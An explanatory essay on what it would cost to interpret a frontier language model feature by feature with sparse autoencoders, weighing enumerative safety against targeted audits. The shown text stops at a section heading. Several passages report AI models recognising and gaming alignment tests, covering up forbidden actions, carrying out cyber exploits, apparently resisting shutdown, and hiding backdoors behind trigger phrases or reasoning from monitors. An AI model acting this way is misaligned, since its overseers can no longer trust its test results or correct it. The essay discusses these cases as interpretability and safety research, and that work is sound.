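# What it would cost to interpret a frontier AI model feature by feature

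## What it means to interpret a model feature by feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behavior. One of its main methods splits a language model's internal activity into a very large number of components, called features, and attaches a short description to each. Applied completely, the method would produce a labelled inventory of everything the model computes with. The cost of that inventory depends on what it takes to find, label and check one feature, and on how many features there are. The number of features is much harder to estimate.

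### Neurons and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Later layers get all their information about the text from these activations. Google's open model Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each activation, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026). The smaller Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each activation.

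Layers also contain neurons, hidden units that each output a single number. Neurons are already part of the model, so the obvious plan is to explain them one at a time. In 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a small, old model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*).

Most neurons in language models do not stand for one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One member of the team rated a sample of neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a guess about what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

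The usual explanation for the mixing is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that enters the activation more strongly the more the concept is present. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so a model can store far more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. The overlap makes one active concept look like faint activity in others, but this interference is rare and does little harm if each concept appears only rarely.

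Elhage and colleagues studied a toy network that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. If there are more concepts than neurons, not every concept can have its own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, and some neurons have to respond to several concepts.

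Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons mix concepts. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which it could not occur, some with only one neuron active at a time, and the neurons still mixed concepts. In their explanatory example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common contexts are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one context only, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two contexts. The team concluded that changing a model's design would not produce neurons that each represent a single concept, and began decomposing trained models instead.

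### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list with one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. This list is the sparse code. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the few numbers that are not zero. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the two steps for an activation **x** are:

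fᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

**x̂** = **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here fᵢ(**x**) is how active feature *i* is, **e**ᵢ is the pattern the encoder matches against the activation, and **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rebuilt activation **x̂** is just a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. Training adjusts all the patterns, directions and constants to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over a great many activations:

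‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The term on the left is the reconstruction error. The term on the right is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, and the constant λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the encoder could reconstruct every activation very well by spreading it over thousands of features, but the result would not help anyone understand the model. When the penalty is included, the total is lowest for a set of directions that recur across many texts, with only a few active at once. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, fewer than 300 of the 34 million features were active on the average token.

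This penalty is known to make active features come out weaker than they should. Some newer autoencoders penalise the number of active features instead of their strength, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) do for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. No version of the loss measures whether a feature makes sense to a person, so researchers have to check that afterwards. Templeton and colleagues call their loss a proxy for interpretability, which is what they actually wanted.

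An autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it learns. Some features are never active on any text, and researchers call these dead and the rest live. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 of 4,096 features were dead.

### One feature from start to finish

That same dictionary contains a feature for Arabic script, and its history runs through every step that full coverage would have to repeat.

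Bricken and colleagues first ran a very small language model, with one layer and 512 neurons, on a large body of text and collected 8 billion activations. They then trained the autoencoder on these activations, with nothing in the training to steer it towards Arabic.

They then looked up the texts on which the feature was active. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires. That share rises to 98% when the feature is strongly active and falls to 25% when it is barely active, so someone who looked only at the strongest examples would overestimate how specific the feature is to Arabic script.

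A person can read such examples and write "Arabic script" in a few seconds. For thousands of features, the team used Anthropic's model Claude to write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline that labels features at much larger scale. They run the model under study over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which the feature is active, and prompt a second language model for a short description. One feature, active on phrases like "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", got a label that begins "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Labels based only on the excerpts where a feature is most active tend to be crisp but miss much of what the feature does, while labels based on excerpts spread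 evenly over all activation strengths can be too vague to be useful.

The next step is to score the label automatically. A language model is given the label, but not the feature's activity, and predicts where the feature is active in new text. Bricken and colleagues had Claude make 540 such predictions per feature and measured how well they matched the feature's actual activity. Scoring can easily cost more than labelling. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), scoring accounted for $45 of the roughly $50 spent on 540 features.

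The Arabic feature could also be checked without a language model, because software can recognise Arabic characters directly. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and the presence of Arabic script was 0.74. The correlation is below 1 partly because the feature does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic-script feature fires instead. Bricken and colleagues say they chose their examples because they were easy to check in this way. Few features are, and there is no simple test, for example, for whether a passage is about fantasy games.

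All of this concerns what the feature responds to. Finding out whether the model uses the feature takes a causal test. When Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the feature at its highest observed value, and the model's continuation matched the feature's label. Templeton and colleagues ran this second kind of test on a full-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

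The meaning of some features first becomes clear in the causal test. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern, so a label based on those texts alone would have been poor.

### Three meanings of "every feature"

Full coverage means taking every feature through these steps, but people sometimes use "every feature" to refer to different sets.

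Interpreting a model feature by feature may mean interpreting every feature in one dictionary. Researchers choose the number of features before training the dictionary, and labelling them all is routine for a dictionary of moderate size.

Interpreting a model feature by feature may mean interpreting every feature at every layer. An autoencoder learns from the activations of a single layer, so its dictionary covers only that layer (*ScopeSAE*, 2026), and covering a whole model takes at least one dictionary per layer. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to the one with 27 billion parameters. A layer can also take more than one dictionary. For two of the Qwen3 models, He and colleagues trained dictionaries at three places within each layer: the output of the attention step, the output of the neurons, and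 the running total that the layer passes on. Templeton and colleagues suspect that training often spreads a concept across several neighbouring layers, in which case adding up the features from every layer would count that concept several times.

Interpreting a model feature by feature may instead mean interpreting every concept the model represents, which is presumably what someone worried about a hidden danger would want. A dictionary does not list all of these, because a concept in the model may have no feature in the dictionary, or several, as Arabic script does. It is also unclear what counts as a concept the model represents. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last, though they admitted it is slightly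 circular. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features that an unlimited dictionary would recover. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, even at the one layer they studied, and thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding them all.

So we can estimate the cost of interpreting every feature in one dictionary, or in one dictionary per layer, but not the cost of interpreting every concept in the model, because we have no count of those concepts.

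### The cost formula and the reference case

The steps above translate into a simple sum, where N is the number of features:

total = dictionary compute + N × (label + automatic score + causal test) + human checking

Dictionary compute covers running the model to collect activations and training an autoencoder on them, for every layer. The middle term grows in direct proportion to N, so a fraction of a cent per feature starts to matter once N is in the billions. Human checking cannot grow in proportion to N. Bricken and colleagues blind-rated 162 features and neurons, and they call even that labour-intensive. In practice people check a sample, and the cost depends on how much confidence they want.

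A developer would have to repeat part of this work for each new version of the model, and how much depends on how far the new version differs from the old. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a test on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked tokens. Dictionaries from the base model did nearly as well inside the instruction-tuned version as dictionaries made for that version, except at the deepest layer. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 3 1B. After a pruning method removed half the model's weights, the existing dictionary left 2.4% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% before. Google DeepMind still fine-tuned a counterpart of every pretrained-model dictionary for the chat version, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

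These tests measure how well a dictionary rebuilds activations. A dictionary could keep rebuilding them well even if some of its features no longer matched their labels, so at least some rescoring looks unavoidable. A model trained from scratch needs new dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their small model from a different random start and found a close match to the Arabic feature in it, with a correlation of 0.91. Old labels might therefore carry over to matching features, but the team had to train another dictionary to find the match.

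Calculating a cost from the formula requires a value for N. The reference case assumes a model with 34 million features at each of 100 layers, or 3.4 billion in all. The number of features per layer is better supported than the number of layers. The largest dictionary that Anthropic published for Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model of March 2024, has 34 million features, but it covers only a single layer in the middle of the model. The 100 layers are a guess by an outside commentator, Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size.

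The true figure for a current frontier model could be much higher or lower. Such a model may well need larger dictionaries than Claude 3 Sonnet did, and using three dictionaries per layer would triple the count. But about 65% of the features in the 34-million dictionary were dead, and a dead feature has no texts to base a label on. If that share held at every layer, only about 1.2 billion of the 3.4 billion features would be live.

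## Three views: label everything, audit by question, or doubt the list

Whether a billion or more features are worth labelling depends on how the finished list could be used. Some researchers think that only a complete list could show that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Others, now including the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, prefer to start from a specific worry about a model's behaviour and examine only what is relevant to it. A third group doubts that a dictionary's features are the right things to list. If they are correct, finishing the list would prove little.

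### A complete list as a safety argument

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the first to study neural networks systematically from the inside. His *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) sets a long-term target of supporting claims people would like to make, such as that a powerful model will never lie to them. He points out that machine learning rarely deals in such claims. It usually measures average performance over some range of inputs, whereas "never" also covers inputs unlike any that people have tried.

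Testing more inputs does not solve the problem if the model might be deceptive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from the answer, but you would not rely on it. He makes a similar point about jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Testers can learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding it, but if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks.

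Olah's proposed way out has become known as enumerative safety. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model that never lies does not lie on any input, including inputs that no tester has tried.
2. Testers can only try a sample of inputs, and a deceptive model may behave well on that sample.
3. Whatever the model does on any input, it does with the same finite set of features.
4. So someone who knew every feature and what it does could go through the list and check whether any of them serves to deceive.

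Olah is much more tentative than this. He writes that a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over", but he calls the idea vague and highly speculative and says it has a significant chance of not working. Researchers would also have to solve superposition first, and then make the methods work on very large models.

Step 3 makes this approach attractive, because nobody can go through all possible inputs, but a large computing budget might handle a few billion features. Step 3 also requires the list to be complete. If a dictionary contains 99% of a model's features, the dangerous one may be in the missing 1%, and studying the 99% more carefully can't rule that out. An auditor who searches only for known dangers has a worse version of this problem, since the danger may be one that nobody has thought of.

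Olah's second argument against starting from a hypothesis is that people tend to find what they look for. His example is an image model that recognises dog heads. The layer just before the dog-head detector already detects snouts, fur and eyes, so a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations) will find a "dog detector" there, although the layer contains only the parts. A probe for deception could mislead researchers in the same way. It might detect something that usually accompanies deception in their examples, and then fail when one occurs without the other. Working upwards from the features is slower, but Olah thinks it gives researchers a firm basis for checking such claims.

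Step 4 looks like the weakest step. To tell a lie, a model may need only knowledge of the truth, some idea of what the listener believes, and the ability to write a plausible sentence. The features for each of these would pass inspection, because an honest model needs them too. So the list would have to come with an account of how features combine into what researchers call circuits, which is a much bigger job. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits and expected a model to contain millions. He also raises the general form of this objection, asking "So what?" if we knew every concept and circuit in a model. He concedes that there is still a gap between that knowledge and its practical use.

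Amodei's own target is lower than Olah's. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, and he says Anthropic's goal is to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A scan that catches most problems might not need a complete list of features. Amodei thought such a list would be much longer than what has been found so far. He considered the 30 million or so features found in Claude 3 Sonnet a small fraction of the total, and thought that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

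### Reading the neurons instead

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argues that researchers have made interpreting neural networks much harder than it needed to be. He contrasts two approaches. One is to study a network's own neurons and the connections between them, running experiments "at agentic scale", meaning with a great many AI agents. The other is to assume a list of hidden features and train increasingly sophisticated tools to extract them. The field settled on extraction because neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for that, but now thinks he and others misread it.

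The best-known mixed neuron, in an early image model, responded to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now says it was responding to a V shape they share. In language models, he thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from neurons that first detect one thing and later detect related things as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that only about 2–4% of what he counts remains to be understood.

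If Cammarata is right, full coverage would be far cheaper. The units would be neurons, which come with the model, so nobody would have to train a dictionary to find them or guess how many there are. Olah wrote in 2023 that large language models contain millions of neurons, while the reference case has 3.4 billion features, so the list might be hundreds of times shorter. Goodfire has already started this work. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents write descriptions of neurons, tested how well they predict when a neuron fires, and put a neuron atlas online.

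Other researchers disagree sharply about how significant this is. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to the same news report. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the field. OpenAI, however, has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, as The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026.

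The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) raises a more specific objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The writer praises Goodfire's work but recalls that people took up this research because they worried about unexpected behaviour in new situations. The writer argues that how hard a model is to interpret depends on the text researchers use to study it.

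This is a problem for dictionaries too, and a serious one for step 4 of Olah's argument. If a feature is active only on a rare trigger phrase that isn't in the researchers' sample of text, the feature looks dead and gets no label. A mechanism that someone had hidden in a model on purpose would probably look like this. Anyone using the list as proof would have to explain why it is safe to skip the dead features, which can be more than half of a dictionary.

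Olah would also be uneasy about the agents. If we rely on AI to audit AI, we need some reason to trust the auditor, and he worries that interpretability would then tend to fail in the same cases as other safety methods. He compares the result to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which mathematicians have but cannot follow. He would prefer a method people can carry out themselves, or at least one where they verify the important parts. But he accepts that automation may be necessary, and with billions of features it is hard to see an alternative.

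### Paying once for an atlas

There is also an economic case for full coverage, even if it never proves that a model is safe. An ordinary audit answers one question, and the next audit starts more or less from the beginning. If someone had already labelled and checked all the features, every later auditor could look up the relevant ones in minutes.

An atlas that costs *C* to build and saves *s* per audit breaks even after *C*/*s* audits. For example, with invented figures, a $10 million atlas that saved $50,000 per audit would break even after 200 audits. If every new version of the model required redoing a fifth of the atlas, that would add $2 million per version, which would take another 40 audits to recover.

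So a lot depends on how much of an atlas still applies when the model changes. Olah hopes that different networks learn the same features, an idea called universality. If it holds strongly enough, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, and each feature they understood in one model would help them understand the next. If it mostly fails, he and his co-authors wrote in 2020, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year", but companies have shown no sign that they will stop changing them.

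Dictionaries often carry over between versions that share a base model, and neurons seem to keep their roles as well. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in the original training.

The work might also shrink if features come in families. Olah notes that some language models have neurons for a particular word in a particular language, and these form a simple family with two variables. Such a family would have 50,000 members if it covered 1,000 words in 50 languages, but someone who understood the pattern would not need to work out each one separately. He compares this to a large database, which people can understand despite its size because it has a structure.

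The other two quantities in the calculation look less favourable for a frontier model. Most frontier models are closed, so few people outside the company could use the atlas, and the number of audits that benefit may be small. An atlas of a popular open model would have many more users. The saving per audit is small if auditors can do nearly as well without an atlas.

### Why two large teams moved to targeted audits

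Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to believe something close to that last possibility. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of very advanced AI, and judge its methods by whether they help solve those problems.

One reason was the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. At first it measured progress by how accurately a dictionary could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. The numbers improved, but the team could not tell how much that mattered, because nobody expects a dictionary to rebuild activations perfectly and nobody knows how much error is acceptable.

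The team learned more when it tried to use the dictionaries for something. Its prediction that a detector built from a few interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe turned out to be mostly false. But the dictionaries were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether the model has any information about a person or place. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that sparse autoencoders are "actually pretty great" when you don't know what is going on in the model, but work less well than much simpler tools when you already know which concept you want.

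The post's main example comes from Anthropic, whose alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour because the model had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team computed a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour, from the difference between the activations on just two prompts. When they subtracted the direction for "this is a test", the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them, so a finished atlas would have saved very little, at least for this problem.

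Google DeepMind also lists obstacles that it does not expect to go away soon. Models spread some concepts across several layers. Dictionaries leave a substantial part of the activations unexplained, with no sign that this will change. Recent models also reason at length and call other software, which most existing techniques handle badly. A less obvious obstacle is self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts often compensate, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. This matters for the cost formula because full coverage includes a causal test for every feature, and an important feature could show almost no effect when tested.

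The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the next two to five because it considers AGI likely enough to arrive then. A project that is useful only when complete fits that schedule poorly, while a partial method that catches one kind of problem is useful at once.

Nanda does not think anyone will get a complete and reliable account of a model, though one would be valuable. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says, "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough" to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

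The targeted approach also assumes that most features have nothing to do with safety, which few people would dispute. Someone who wants to know whether a model sabotages code doesn't need to interpret its features for Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Critics reply that auditors cannot always tell in advance which features are irrelevant. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, could make sense of the reputation feature in Gemma 2 9B only after they saw its effect on the model's output. This objection shows only that auditors will sometimes miss something, a risk they have to weigh against everything else the money could buy.

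Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of focus a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with more basic research on how models think and generalise.

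Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what safety work now needs. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Someone has to find out why, which often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

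Anthropic's reasons differ from Google DeepMind's and would hold even if decomposition were going well. A team with urgent incidents to investigate might put off a long project it still believed in. Together, the two announcements are therefore weaker evidence against full coverage than they look, because Anthropic was largely deciding what to do first, whereas Google DeepMind was judging the method.

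Lindsey's point about unwritten reasoning also makes part of Google DeepMind's advice look dated. The 2025 post recommends trying the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down, the team read its reasoning, saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and confirmed this by clarifying the prompt. This kind of investigation gets harder as models write down less of what they compute. Researchers will then need to examine their internals more often, but Lindsey proposes monitoring activations directly, which does not require an atlas.

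The change of direction has critics within the field. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that asking how each project will be useful steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Others replied that most progress is piecemeal, and that such work can reduce the risk substantially. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) makes a complaint more directly related to cost. It argues that work on a model's internals carries extra overhead, and that if people judge it only against cheap methods that ignore the internals, the only work that continues will be work that beats those methods on a metric, whether or not it led to any understanding.

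I think this complaint is partly justified when the aim is to find unknown problems. The tasks that Google DeepMind uses to measure progress start with a problem somebody has specified. In one, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers, who do not know the goal, try to discover it. That is a fair test of searching without knowing the answer, but the people who set it still had to think of the goal. The team is aware of the general danger and gives the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" but then misses every strategic lie.

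### Why a finished dictionary might prove little

Both the safety argument and the atlas argument assume there is a definite list to complete. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that dictionaries provide one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one correct version), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary would approach such a set.

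To test whether a dictionary was complete, Leask and colleagues added features to it one at a time from a larger dictionary for the same layer. Some made the smaller dictionary better at rebuilding activations, so they must have carried information it lacked. For example, a feature for the phrase "make sure" had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there.

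This is a problem because larger dictionaries not only add what was missing but also merge features that smaller dictionaries keep apart. They do this because the training loss favours activating fewer features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover them with six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

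The sparsity penalty favours a single feature for blue squares over separate features for blue and square. Suppose the directions for blue and square, **u** and **v**, are at right angles and have length 1, and a blue square adds **u** + **v** to the activation. The penalty grows with total feature activity, which is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate features but only √2, or about 1.41, with a single feature pointing along **u** + **v**. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, so the combined feature gives the lower loss. Autoencoders that penalise the number of active features instead also favour the combined version, because it uses one feature rather than two.

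The loss does not penalise the extra features, and their number can grow very quickly. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 200 features would be enough to describe every coloured shape, but a dictionary with one feature per combination would need 10,000. At a fixed price per label, the larger dictionary would cost fifty times as much to label and give the same information.

Leask and colleagues found signs of this in real dictionaries. When they trained a second, much smaller autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary, many of those directions turned out to be sums of simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives the right list, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

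The researchers are cautious about how far this result generalizes. They studied two fairly small models and no dictionary near the size of Anthropic's largest. They are also unsure whether canonical units exist, and other methods might still find them.

I think this damages the case for full coverage less than it first appears to, because enumerative safety does not need all three properties. If every feature in a dictionary were labelled correctly and nothing were missing, it would not matter much that a different dictionary could have divided things up differently, or that "Einstein" is a compound. Compounds make the list longer and more expensive, but they don't let anything go unchecked the way missing features do. Incompleteness is therefore the real threat to the safety argument, and nobody knows how to tell when a dictionary is complete.

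Even with a perfect list of features, researchers would also have to know how the features affect one another to understand what a model does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how two features can appear strongly connected even though the connection plays no useful part in the model's behaviour. This happens because all the effects between features pass through activations that have far fewer numbers than there are features, so the connections overlap much as the features do. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections that went unused over millions of tokens because the two features in each were never active together.

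In the reference case, two neighbouring layers with 34 million features each have more than a quadrillion possible connections between them. Even after labelling every feature correctly, someone would still have to work out which connections are real before they could say what the model does with its features. The problem with step 4 of Olah's argument applies here too, because a dangerous mechanism may be a combination of harmless parts.

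### Where the views overlap

Several people are linked to more than one of the three positions. Nanda, who argues for targeted work, and Curt Tigges, who later led Goodfire's study of neurons, both co-wrote the Leask paper. Cammarata combines two of the positions. He firmly rejects dictionaries, but he wants to understand the whole network and is more optimistic about doing so than almost anyone.

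Nobody holding these views thinks that an existing dictionary is complete, and most agree that dictionaries are useful now for suggesting explanations a researcher would not have thought of. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not want everyone to stop. Amodei supports his case for seeing the whole model with an example of a targeted audit, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams, some of them using interpretability tools, tried to find it.

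So a company could reasonably combine these approaches by labeling the features of one or two dictionaries, using them for leads, and relying on simpler tools once it knew what it was looking for. The dispute is about whether it should then go on to label everything.

### What divides them

Part of the disagreement is about the number of features. If neurons are good enough units, the list has a known length and may already be affordable to label. If a small model contains a billion concepts, as Amodei suspects, and dictionaries add compounds of those concepts, the list could cost more to label than any budget allows. The computing needed to find the features also depends on whether neurons are good enough, because studying neurons requires no dictionary, while the reference case requires a very large one at each of 100 layers.

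The price of a label matters much more to someone who wants to label every feature than to an auditor who looks at a few hundred. At one cent each, labels for the 3.4 billion features of the reference case would cost $34 million, and at a tenth of a cent they would cost $3.4 million. The lower price would save the auditor only a few dollars.

It is harder to know that the labels are right, because the two sides need different standards of accuracy. An auditor can check the few features that turn out to matter. Someone who wants to use the whole list as evidence of safety needs nearly all the labels to be right, including those of rarely active features. If 1% of the labels in a list of 1.2 billion live features were wrong, 12 million features would be mislabeled, and nobody would know which ones.

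A company that spent very little on safety could not pay for an atlas, and one that spent a great deal would still have to consider what else the money could buy. Researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years will also care how soon the atlas would be ready.

The most important question may be what targeted audits miss. An atlas of every feature adds only convenience and perhaps some reassurance if audits reliably find problems that nobody told the auditors to expect. But if audits mostly find problems people already suspected, the original argument for looking at everything still stands, however expensive that is.

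## How many features there are, and whether the list is fixed

Much of the evidence on N, the number of features, for a commercial model comes from Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

### What the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same middle layer of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The share of dead features was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the second and 65% in the largest. The number of live features therefore grew much more slowly than dictionary size, from about 1 million to 2.7 million to 12 million.

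Another test suggests that the layer still had more features to find, despite that result. To see whether a dictionary covered a concept, the team gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude labeled each one, and a person judged whether any label was specifically about the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the team could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

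According to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, if a dictionary has fewer features than the layer has concepts, some concepts go missing or have to share a feature. If it has more, the spare features are dead or duplicate others. The 34-million-feature dictionary had both dead features and missing concepts, so neither symptom is much help in working out the right size.

The dead count is also somewhat uncertain. The team called a feature dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens has only a 1% chance of firing in that sample, so it would almost certainly count as dead even if it worked perfectly. Most of the 22 million dead features are probably wasted capacity, since Templeton and colleagues thought better training could reduce their number. But the 1.2 billion live features in the reference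 case include only those that fire often enough to show up in a modest sample.

### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

The same study found that a concept's chance of having a feature depends heavily on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appears in text like the training data. Elements that come up often almost always had a feature, and elements that come up rarely did not. For each dictionary, the team found the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature. It was always slightly below this:

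threshold frequency ≈ 1 / (number of live features)

A dictionary with 12 million live features should cover most concepts that appear at least once in 12 million tokens. This may follow from Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary picks up concepts roughly in order of frequency, doubling its size extends its coverage to concepts half as common.

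A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear 10,000 times in 10 trillion tokens of training data. By the rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have an even chance of including this concept, over 80 times as many as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had. If 65% of the features were dead again, the dictionary would need 2.9 billion features in total. These figures are for one layer. For 100 layers, the rule gives 100 billion live features, compared with 1.2 billion in the reference case. The text needed to train the dictionaries would also grow roughly in proportion to the number of features.

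This helps explain why Templeton and colleagues thought they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, though they also wondered whether "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

The rule extrapolates far beyond the three dictionaries it is based on, and it relies on names that are easy to count. A text search can find every mention of "lead" (along with some that, as the team admits, have nothing to do with the metal), but no search can count every passage in which somebody hides a motive. It is therefore hard to say how large a dictionary must be to cover the concepts that matter most for safety, some of which may be quite common.

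A missing feature doesn't always mean missing information. For example, a dictionary can represent New York City without a dedicated feature if it has one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. An auditor could identify the city, but only by reading the two features together, and a list of separate labels doesn't help much with that.

### Why a larger dictionary may not approach a true total

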